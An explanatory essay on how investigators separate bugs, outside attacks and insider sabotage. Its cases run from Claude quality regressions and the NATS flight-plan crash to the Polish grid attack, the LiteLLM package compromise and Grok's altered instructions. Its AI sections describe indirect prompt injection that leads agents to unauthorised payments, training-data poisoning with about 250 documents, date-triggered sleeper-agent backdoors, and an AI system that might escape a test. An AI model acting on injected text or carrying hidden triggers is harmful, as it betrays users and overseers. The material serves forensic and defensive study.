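Faulty changes are harder to find when several do harm at once. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was giving worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three independent faults: the company's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some answers, and chose lower-quality wording too often.

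The faults overlapped in time and in the models they affected. According to Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug degraded some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August. Another affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, so Sonnet 4 had both bugs for ten days. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had fixed these two but was still investigating complaints about a third model, Opus 4.1. Three days later it reported that it had found the root causes. The company said it never lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand.

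In the worst hour of Claude's performance problems, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went wrong, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

Overlapping bugs can also make a successful repair look like a failure. Suppose 2% of answers are normally poor, one bug spoils another 4%, and a second bug spoils 3%. Fixing the larger bug lowers the total from 9% to 5%, which is still more than twice the normal rate. An engineer might then undo the fix, thinking it had missed the cause.

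Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default level of reasoning to make it faster, and it reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, which made Claude forgetful, and engineers fixed it on 10 April.
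- On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Only the March changes overlapped, but users who saw an improvement on 10 April had a new problem within a week. The lower reasoning setting worked as Anthropic intended, so it was not a coding error, but the company later decided that it had made the wrong trade-off.

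Engineers took more than a week to find the forgetfulness bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, hid it from staff. The company has since said more of its staff will use exactly the version customers have.

Engineers found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each, a method known as ablation. One test showed a 3% drop in performance. Several weeks of earlier testing had found no loss, so the engineers needed a wider set of tests as well as ablation to find the problem.

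### A failure with no change to find

The log of recent changes won't show a flaw that has been there for years. NATS, which runs most of the UK's air traffic control, had no upgrades under way on 28 August 2023, a public holiday. At 08:32 its system for processing flight plans and the backup both stopped within 20 seconds of receiving one flight plan. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

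The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what the software did with it:

1. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace.
2. It looked in the airline's original plan for the point where the aircraft would leave. That point wasn't there, and neither was the next one along the route.
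3. It tried the point after that, Deauville in France, which has the code DVL.
4. It found DVL in the original plan. But this DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached Britain.

The software now had a flight that left the UK before entering it. The software shut itself down, as designed, to avoid sending controllers false data. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and room, but it ran the same software and received the same plan. In the beta-factor model, β was low for a power failure and close to 100% for this bug.

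Engineers restarted the system repeatedly. Each time it reconnected, another system sent it the same flight plan and it stopped again. The repeated failures suggested a problem with the input rather than the hardware, but the log entry didn't identify the flight plan, and the engineers didn't know it was still in a queue.

They contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. By 12:58 its engineers had worked out that one message kept arriving, and they had the NATS operator move the waiting messages to a separate queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. The engineers isolated the message before anyone understood why it was harmful, so a successful repair doesn't prove that anyone knows the cause.

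The flaw dated from 2018. A NATS design guide described how the software should handle such a route, but the manufacturer's programmers left that part out. The system then processed more than 15 million flight plans without trouble. NATS found that the failure needed six conditions at once, including two points with the same code on opposite sides of the UK and an exit point missing from the original plan.

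NATS's preliminary report, published a week after the failure, explained the error and on that basis ruled out any cyber-related contribution. The explanation shows that the system could fail without an intruder, but an attacker who knew about the flaw could have exploited it just by filing a suitable flight plan. The better evidence against an attack is that the flight plan that caused the failure came from an airline, French Bee, which filed it for a regular flight and followed the international rules.

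### Why replay is harder with language models

The flight plan stopped the British software every time, but a language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. One reason is deliberate randomness. The model scores each possible next word, and the program that runs it picks at random among the likely ones. Engineers can reproduce the same picks if they recorded the random seed, the number that starts the random process, or they can turn the randomness off so that the program always picks the highest-scoring word.

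The answers may still differ, because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up long sums. Computers round numbers as they add, so splitting a sum differently can change the result.

For example, suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 four times. It rounds each result of 100.4 back to 100, so the total stays at 100. If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and 100 + 1.6 rounds to 102. If this total is one word's score and a rival word scores 101, the model picks the rival with the first order of addition but not with the second. It then chooses every later word based on different preceding text.

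In a September 2025 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab concluded that nearly all language model services give varying results mainly because server load changes, which changes how many requests are processed together in a batch. Traffic may have been unusually heavy during a mass failure, so an investigator who later replays one request on a quiet machine does not recreate the original batch and may get a different result.

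Engineers can prevent this by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this method, Thinking Machines Lab got identical output in 1,000 runs of one model, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). But the method is slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the whole batch's output by 56%. LLM-42 instead computes answers the fast way, checks them, and redoes any that don't match.

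Variation can also come from sources other than batch size. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. They also varied how the program divided a long prompt and whether it reused earlier calculations. With one small Llama model, three of the four set-ups gave identical scores in every comparison. With a small Gemma model, all four gave some mismatches in every kind of test. The team's own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it ran more slowly than the ordinary modes. A score mismatch doesn't always change the word the model chooses, but an investigator can't assume the word stayed the same.

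For image generators, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that results also vary with the batch even when the seed is fixed, and reported no known equivalent fix that anyone had evaluated.

Repeatable modes help an investigation mainly if the operator was using one when the failure happened. Switching one on afterwards gives a consistent answer, but not necessarily the one the customer received. If the mode was off, investigators can instead replay the input many times and compare how often the old and new versions fail. If the new version fails in 60 of 200 runs and the old one in 4 of 200, the difference is about eight standard errors, far too large for chance. Rarer failures need more runs: a fault that appears on average once in 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 200, and investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

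A replay also needs the documents and tool replies from the day of the failure. If a web page has changed since then, the model receives a different input even though the user's question is the same. When replaying an agent's run, investigators should feed it the recorded replies and disconnect the real tools. Otherwise, an agent that deleted a database could delete it again during the replay.

### When unrelated models make the same mistake

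Investigators can also replay the input on models that were not involved in the failure. If models from several suppliers all fail, the cause is probably in the input or in something the models learned, rather than in one company's latest update. Models from different suppliers fail on the same input more often than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, but accurate models tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible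 than the others.

An investigator who finds very high agreement between models' wrong answers after a joint failure should look for a hidden shared component, such as a common base model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. These correlations probably overstate how many flaws the models share, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that failures were more closely correlated between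 two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. Buying from a second supplier may therefore give less protection as models improve.

Programs written by AI share mistakes too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote versions of the same missile-defence program. In the repeat, AI coding agents wrote 48 versions, using various models and three programming languages. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

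Having three versions vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios had none. The British review asked NATS to re-examine where it uses different software for its backups. A separately written backup might well have handled the Paris flight plan, because the design guide covered the problem and the omission was only in the code. If the guide had been wrong, two teams working from it could have made the same mistake.

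### A faulty change may be deliberate

The main mistake is to stop once a harmful change turns up in the log, because the change could have been deliberate. Suppose somebody at Cloudflare had known about the limit of 200 features and changed the database permissions to exceed it. The first errors would still have appeared at 11:28, the old file would still have restored the service, and a laboratory copy would have crashed the same way.

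Cloudflare said that no malicious activity had caused the outage, directly or indirectly, and its account gives good reasons to believe this. The permissions change was part of a wider project to improve security and reliability, engineers were introducing it gradually, and it caused the outage only because a separate query relied on an old assumption. But these details come from the company, so an outside investigator would want to see who proposed and approved the change, what tests they ran, and whether anyone involved knew about the limit.

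Recovery after a rollback is also ambiguous because reinstalling an earlier version replaces whatever was on the machine, including any files an intruder altered without leaving an entry in the change log. The service recovers, and investigators blame the most recent logged change. Comparing the fingerprints of the preserved files with those of the approved version would expose the alteration.

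## Check for an attack from outside

An unexplained failure may still be an accident caused by a bug that nobody has found yet. To show that someone attacked from outside, investigators need positive evidence, which comes in four main kinds: unauthorised access, unapproved changes to files, communication with unfamiliar outside machines, and a series of steps that serves a purpose. An attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 left all four kinds.

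### The evidence from Poland

That day, intruders damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms and tried to wipe the computers at a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The farms kept generating power, but grid operators lost contact with them. The table combines findings from the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that handles computer attacks, with one finding from the security company ESET.

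| Kind of evidence | What investigators found | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Log-ins to the heat plant through the Tor anonymity network and hijacked machines | An employee who was travelling or using a privacy service |
| Altered files | Corrupted control software, labelled as a version that none of the affected farms used | A damaged download |
| Outside communication | A program set to connect to a server used by a children's programming school in Vladivostok | A supplier's monitoring service |
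| Purposeful steps | Devices reset, then given new passwords and unreachable network addresses | A technician's failed repair |

The corrupted software is especially hard to explain as an accident. A damaged download of the farms' own software would have had one of their version numbers. This file didn't, so CERT Polska concluded that the attacker had probably obtained it elsewhere. The school in Vladivostok was probably another victim, since ESET thinks someone had hijacked its server.

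At the farms, the damage moved through the devices in order of network address, which suggests that a program did some of the work. A maintenance program might also work in that order, but resetting a device, changing its password and then giving it an unreachable address only slows the repair. Some farms' logs also recorded network scans and log-in attempts on 25 December, four days before the damage.

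### The heat plant that blamed its contractor

At about 7 a.m. on the same day, a steam turbine and a water-treatment system stopped at a smaller Polish plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, so the plant assumed the contractor's engineers had made a mistake. It reported the stoppage for information only, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

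CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. The timing was a good reason to look but didn't prove there had been an attack, and much of the evidence was gone. Plant staff had reset the stopped controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The intruder had got in through a small industrial computer and wrecked it, and a laboratory could recover nothing useful from it.

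The investigators worked backwards, testing one explanation at a time. They first suspected that the wrecked computer had been open to the internet, but records of Polish internet addresses ruled this out. They then learned that the computer had a SIM card for a private mobile network, which a grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. A configuration error let any device on that network contact any other.

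The mobile company's logs and the plant's network records had matching times, and together they showed that the intruder had come from a router at a wind farm. The intruder had reset that router too, but its old software kept the event log through a reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

The reconstruction took more than three months. It showed failed log-ins and network scans in the week before Christmas, and connections to three controllers on Christmas Day. On 29 December the intruder was active from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m., so the intruder was still in the network when staff began repairs at 7:30. A contractor's mistake that morning can't explain the earlier activity. A malicious contractor could have caused it, but would have had little reason to come in through a wind farm that had no other connection to the plant.

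### Triton: two shutdowns at a Saudi plant

In 2017, an attack on the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia went unnoticed for two months. The system, Schneider Electric's Triconex, shuts equipment down when conditions become dangerous. In June, it stopped part of the plant for no apparent reason.

Accounts of the first inquiry differ. According to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, who later helped investigate, said that Schneider had collected logs and blamed a mechanical failure without examining the rest of the plant. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. It said the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that their memory had cleared when they lost power. Schneider said it could therefore test only whether the processors worked, and that they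 did.

If Schneider is right, its tests could not have found the attack. But the shutdown was still unexplained after the tests found no fault in the parts, and the plant restarted anyway.

On 4 August the safety system shut down part of the plant again. E&E News, which covers the energy industry, reports that engineers searched more widely this time and found unusual traffic between the office network and the workstations that controlled the plant. Investigators then discovered the malware, now called Triton. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) says it disguised itself as Triconex's own program for reading logs. At first nobody could rule out an insider, but an insider became less likely once investigators found a badly configured firewall that let outsiders in.

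The attackers probably didn't mean to cause either shutdown. The controllers stopped because the attackers' code failed an internal check. The security company FireEye, quoted by TechTarget, pointed out that a simple halt command would have stopped the plant. The attackers instead kept trying to install working code, which suggested they wanted more than a shutdown.

Triton was also built to hide its failures. After a failed attempt, it tried to return the controller to normal, and if that didn't work, it overwrote itself with invalid data (MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods). So a controller could look healthy by the time an engineer examined it.

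### LiteLLM: a crash that exposed stolen passwords

A bug in the attackers' code also exposed the compromise of LiteLLM, a free package that lets programs use AI models from many suppliers. On 24 March 2026 someone published a malicious version, 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch was testing an add-on for a programming tool, and the add-on installed LiteLLM automatically. His computer ran out of memory and froze, according to Red Sky Alliance.

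The crash looked like an ordinary software fault, and the attackers had caused it by mistake. Their file ran every time Python started, and it started Python again, so the copies multiplied until the machine ran out of memory.

McMahon traced the problem to the new package and found a file that someone had encoded twice to hide its contents. The file collected passwords and security keys and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the project. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the project's public code page also had no release with that version number. The missing release alone could have been a clerical error, but a disguised file that sends passwords to an outsider could not be an honest mistake.

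Version 1.82.7 was malicious too. Willison (2026) notes in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that its code ran only if a program loaded the affected part of the package, whereas installing 1.82.8 was enough. FutureSearch added the earlier version to its warning later that day. The Triton and LiteLLM attacks both came to light because the attackers' code malfunctioned, so known attacks probably include too few of those whose code worked properly.

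### Illinois: a broken pump and a Russian log-in

The opposite mistake happened at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. A pump burned out in November 2011, and someone checking the control system's logs found a log-in from a Russian internet address five months earlier. A state intelligence centre reported that hackers had broken in and destroyed the pump. News stories soon described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

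The log-in was in the name of Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the control system. Nobody phoned Mimlitz before the centre issued its report. He later told *Wired* that he had logged in while on a family holiday in Russia, because he had been asked to check some of the utility's data. The pump had worn out, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no evidence of an intrusion when they examined the logs.

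The log correctly recorded a Russian address. But the centre wrongly treated a foreign address as proof of an unauthorised person, then connected it to damage five months later, although it had no record of a harmful command in between. In Poland, investigators could trace the intruder from device to device and on to the controllers that stopped.

### Routes that reach many AI systems at once

To disrupt many AI systems together, an attacker needs to get at something they share.

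| Route | Trace that remains | How reliably investigators can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised software package | A file that doesn't match the project's published code; connections to unfamiliar machines | Usually well, if a copy of the installed package survives |
| Malicious content that agents read | The text itself, followed by a harmful tool call | Well with complete logs, poorly without them |
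| Poisoned training data | The harmful examples, and their effect on the weights | Well in small tests; much less certain for large language models |
| Hidden trigger in a model | A word or pattern that the failed inputs share | Often possible after the trigger has worked, much harder before |

McMahon's company received LiteLLM through an add-on that it had not chosen for that purpose, which shows how far a package can spread. After a mass failure, investigators can list every package on the failed machines, including those that other packages installed, and compare their fingerprints with those of copies built from the published code. This comparison won't expose an attacker who has also changed the published code, so investigators would next check that code's edit history.

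### Malicious content that many agents read

The EchoLeak email, which hid instructions for Copilot, was an example of indirect prompt injection. If a thousand agents read the same malicious page, all of them may misbehave even though their models, code and servers are unchanged.

Investigators can test a suspect passage by replaying the recorded run with and without it. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment in 45 of 50 runs with the passage and in none of 50 without it, the passage almost certainly caused the payment. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a company that has the logs but not the model's weights can do this kind of reconstruction.

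The replay has to use the recorded text rather than the live page, because a website can send an AI agent different text from what it shows in a person's browser. If an investigator visits the page a week later and sees nothing odd, that is only weak evidence that the agents received harmless text.

A passage that causes harm may have been written without meaning to. A maintenance guide might tell human staff to delete a folder of old files, and an agent that reads the guide might follow that instruction. Text that addresses AI systems directly or is invisible to human readers is better evidence of an attack. Investigators should also find out who posted the passage and when.

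### Tracing poisoned training data

An attacker can poison a model by putting harmful examples where its developer will collect training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger models had trained on far more text.

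Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a method for finding such examples in *Poison Forensics* (2022). It starts from the model, its training data and a recorded mistake that the poison caused, and then works by elimination:

1. Sort the training examples into groups according to how each one affects the model's weights.
2. Make a copy of the model forget one group, using a shortcut that avoids training it again from the start.
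3. If the copy still makes the mistake as strongly as before, treat the group as innocent and discard it.
4. Divide the remaining examples into new groups and repeat until only examples that contribute to the mistake are left.

The team tested this on six kinds of poisoning, in models that recognise images or detect malware. Precision, the share of flagged examples that really were poisoned, was above 98.4%. Recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method found, was above 96.8%. At those rates, the method would find 968 of 1,000 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 16 clean ones. It also withstood four attempts by the team to defeat it.

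These results may not hold for large language models, where the poison can be a far smaller share of the data. Suppose a developer trains on 200 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A tool that wrongly flags only one clean document in 10,000 would flag about 20,000 clean documents. Even if it also flagged all 250 poisoned ones, they would make up only about 1% of the flagged documents.

Later work has improved tracing for an easier problem, where there is less to search. In 2025 Baolei Zhang and colleagues presented RAGForensics, which looks for poisoned documents in the collection that an AI system searches before it answers. When a question gets a wrong answer, RAGForensics has a language model judge whether the documents retrieved for that question are poisoned. A system usually retrieves only a few documents for each question.

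Other research has undermined the assumption that a small group of examples must be responsible. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same original model on those numbers, and it developed the same preference, although owls never appeared in the lists. The experiment was not an attack on the Chicago method, but if an effect is spread thinly across a whole dataset, a search for a small group of responsible examples will find little. Records of which model generated the data would then be more useful than the data itself.

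### Finding a hidden trigger

A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until it encounters a particular word, pattern or situation. For the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A trigger based on the date could make every copy of a model fail on the same morning, with no intruder active that day and no recent change to find.

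A failure makes the trigger easier to find because it gives investigators inputs that contain it. They can find a one-word trigger by repeatedly halving a failing input and keeping the half that still causes the failure. For a 1,024-word prompt, this takes about ten steps. The search takes much longer if the trigger is a general topic or two phrases that must appear together.

Searching before anything has failed is harder. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It flagged 36 of 41 models in which a trigger produced a fixed response, and none of 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

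A clean scan can't prove that a model has no trigger. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no practical test of the model's inputs and outputs will reveal.

Some triggers arise by accident. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that certain strings, including the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp", made OpenAI's GPT models give evasive, insulting or unrelated answers, probably because the strings had their own entries in the models' vocabulary but hardly appeared in the training text. To show that someone planted a trigger, investigators need evidence beyond the strange behaviour itself, such as training examples that pair the trigger with the harm and a record of who added them.

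### Planted clues in Olympic Destroyer

An operator can remove a malicious package and replace stolen passwords without knowing who was responsible. Identifying the attacker is a separate finding that often depends on clues an attacker can fake.

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the Games' Wi-Fi, website and ticketing. Analysts named it Olympic Destroyer. Within days, security companies had found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

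The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a small record called a Rich header in each program, which describes the tools used to build it. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in an earlier Lazarus program.

Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, checked the header against the rest of the file. The header described programming tools from 1998, but the program contained code from a version released in 2010. Someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program. This showed that the attackers wanted North Korea to be blamed, but it didn't identify them.

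FireEye's Michael Matonis instead followed the web addresses behind the attackers' infected documents. They led to a domain that the FBI had linked to the 2016 hacking of American state election boards. A header is easy to copy, but faking a connection to servers used years earlier would have taken much more planning. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and others by the group known as Sandworm.

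### Who attacked Poland and the Saudi plant?

Analysts disagreed about the Polish attack in a similar way. ESET attributed the file-erasing malware to Sandworm with medium confidence. The malware treated small and large files differently, as an earlier Sandworm program had, and the attackers distributed it similarly. ESET also knew of no other group that had recently used such malware against targets in the EU. But Sandworm had usually concealed its operations in Poland, and ESET had not seen how the intruders first got in.

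CERT Polska thought the similarities were too general to identify who wrote the malware. It found that the hijacked servers and routers used in the attack largely overlapped with those of a different group, known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. In July 2026, Britain and EU member states attributed the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Holyrood reports that Britain treats Centre 16 and Static Tundra as the same group. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that the Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations.

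The evidence for Static Tundra is better than the evidence for Sandworm because it covers more of the attack. ESET suggested that another group might have broken in and handed the victims over to Sandworm. But CERT Polska found the same overlap in the connections used to deploy the malware, which makes a simple handover less likely. The British announcement gives no technical reasons for its conclusion, so it adds no evidence that outsiders can check.

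Investigators at the Saudi plant first had reason to suspect Iran, which had an obvious motive. A group linked to its government had also probed the plant's network. In 2018 FireEye instead linked the intruders to a research institute in Moscow, partly through an internet address registered there, but acknowledged it had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton. A US indictment made public in 2022 charged an employee of a Russian military research institute and attributed two emergency shutdowns to the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022)). More than one intruder can be in a network at once, so finding a known group there doesn't prove that it did the damage.

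AI is also making code less useful as a clue to who wrote it. CERT Polska found that a language model had probably written most of the program that erased files at the Polish manufacturing company. The program had no distinctive features, so investigators could not use it to identify its author. If more attackers use AI to write their code, investigators will have to rely more on servers, accounts and payments, and also consider whether the intruder was a person or an AI system that had got out of a test.

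## Check for sabotage by an insider

Sabotage by an insider is the hardest of the five explanations to separate from an honest mistake, because the access records may look normal. An insider already has a working password and may send the same kind of command every day as part of the job. Investigators may therefore not find a stolen password or an unfamiliar server, which they can look for when the attacker is an outsider.

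A careful saboteur can also choose a change that would pass as an error. Suppose an engineer cuts a robotaxi fleet's timeout for cloud replies from 30 seconds to 3, and the fleet stops the next time the network is slow. The settings file is the same whether the engineer dropped the zero by accident or on purpose.

An insider who sabotaged a system may end up helping to investigate it, because the people who know a system well enough to sabotage it are often the ones the operator calls when it fails. The saboteur can then propose a wrong cause, wipe a machine while "repairing" it, or find out which logs the investigators have. Before assigning any work, the lead investigator should list everyone who could have made the change that caused the failure. Those people can still give advice, but someone else should handle the original evidence.

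### Five tests

| Question | What suggests sabotage | What may be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have made the change? | Only one or two people had the access it needed | A stolen password, a shared account, or an automatic job running under someone's name |
| Did the change bypass review? | The author avoided a check that colleagues normally follow | An urgent repair, or a team that often skips review |
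| Does the code have a legitimate purpose? | It does nothing useful for the organisation | An abandoned test or an unfinished feature |
| Does it hide, or wait for a condition? | It has a misleading name, or does harm only after a certain date or event | An ordinary scheduled job |
| What did the person do before and after? | Rehearsed the harm, deleted records or lied | Routine tidying, or panic after a genuine mistake |

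Knowing who had access only narrows down the suspects. Investigators should also check who had access when the code was changed, which may have been months before the failure. If the code was set to run on a later date, the records for the day of the failure may contain no activity by anyone.

A skipped review matters more when the team rarely skips review. If a team skips review for 30 changes in every 100, one more skipped review means little. If it skips review once in 1,000 changes, and that one change caused the fleet to fail, the skip is suspicious enough to ask the change's author about it.

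The best way to tell sabotage from error is usually to look at what the code is for and whether it was concealed. Programmers often make mistakes in useful code, but a program that is useless to their employer and hides what it does is rarely an accident.

### Eaton: code that checked for one employee's name

In March 2025 a federal jury in Cleveland convicted Davis Lu, a software developer, of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced Lu to four years in prison. Lu worked for Eaton, a power-management company, according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025).

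Eaton reduced Lu's responsibilities and computer access in a 2018 reorganisation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, by 4 August 2019 Lu had put code on the company's servers that crashed them and kept people from logging in. Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer's Systems* (2025) explains that the code kept starting new threads, the separate tasks within a program, without ending the old ones. Programmers also make that mistake by accident, so the crashes alone were weak evidence of sabotage.

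Another piece of code was much harder to explain. It checked whether Lu's account was still active in Active Directory, the company's list of users, and locked everyone out if it was not. It was named "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". When Eaton disabled the account on 9 September 2019, the code affected thousands of users around the world.

Eaton's code looked for one employee's name and then shut out all the others, which serves no business purpose. The timing alone could have been innocent, because programs often stop working when a developer leaves if they run under that developer's account and can no longer log in.

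The name would also be weak evidence by itself, since a colleague could have chosen it to frame Lu. The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer planted a similar false clue. But on the day Lu had to hand in the company laptop, he deleted encrypted data from it and ran a command that made the data unrecoverable. His search history included ways to gain extra privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly. Someone framing Lu would have had to fake all of this as well.

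The verdict establishes that Lu caused damage intentionally, but it doesn't confirm every detail above. Those details come from the prosecutors' summary of court documents and trial evidence. The size of the loss is less certain. Prosecutors put it at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Eaton's own investigators had produced an estimate, but at sentencing the court had not yet decided how much Lu should repay.

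### ByteDance: an accusation about model training

There is much less public evidence about the case at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had fired an intern for allegedly having "maliciously interfered" with the training of an AI model, after posts about the incident spread on Chinese social media, according to Fortune (2024).

ByteDance then sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode (2024) reports that the company claims the intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 because the intern was unhappy with how it allocated resources. The company said this disrupted a research project but no official projects or other business.

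These are ByteDance's claims in a lawsuit, not a court's findings. News of the suit came from the state-owned *Legal Weekly*, and ByteDance declined to comment, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). ByteDance rejected rumours that the damage amounted to millions of dollars and thousands of AI chips, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. The company had reason to play down the harm in public but stress it in court, so an outsider would want to see the training logs.

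Sabotage of training is easy to miss because training fails so often. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. If a saboteur had added one more each day, the weekly total would have risen from about 54 to 61, which is well within ordinary variation (the standard deviation is √54, or about 7). Over the whole run, the extra interruptions would have come to about 2.6 standard deviations, which is suspicious, but a bad batch of chips could cause the same increase.

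If the extra failures affect only one team's work, and continue when that team moves to different machines, faulty hardware is an unlikely cause. Investigators should then compare the team's code with a copy from before the trouble began.

### xAI: "unauthorised" can mean several things

xAI gave three explanations for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In February, users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, according to Fortune (2025). If that is right, the change bypassed review but was not sabotage, because the employee meant no harm.

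xAI gave the second explanation after Grok's posts about "white genocide" in May. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. PST on 14 May, in a statement quoted by 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). (California was on daylight time, so 3:15 PST would have been 4:15 on local clocks, and an investigator comparing that time with log-in records would need to know which one xAI meant.) The company said someone had circumvented its review process, and it promised new checks on employees' changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

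xAI did not publish who had changed Grok's instructions or why. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee made the change, while WAVY's version of the story noted that the company had not identified the person. Grok gave users an account of the altered instructions, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned that chatbots invent things and that nobody should trust Grok on this.

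In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, and this time xAI said a code update had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) pointed instead to an instruction xAI had openly published that month, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Both may have contributed, but accidentally restoring old instructions would be a coding error, while the published instruction was a decision that had a bad result.

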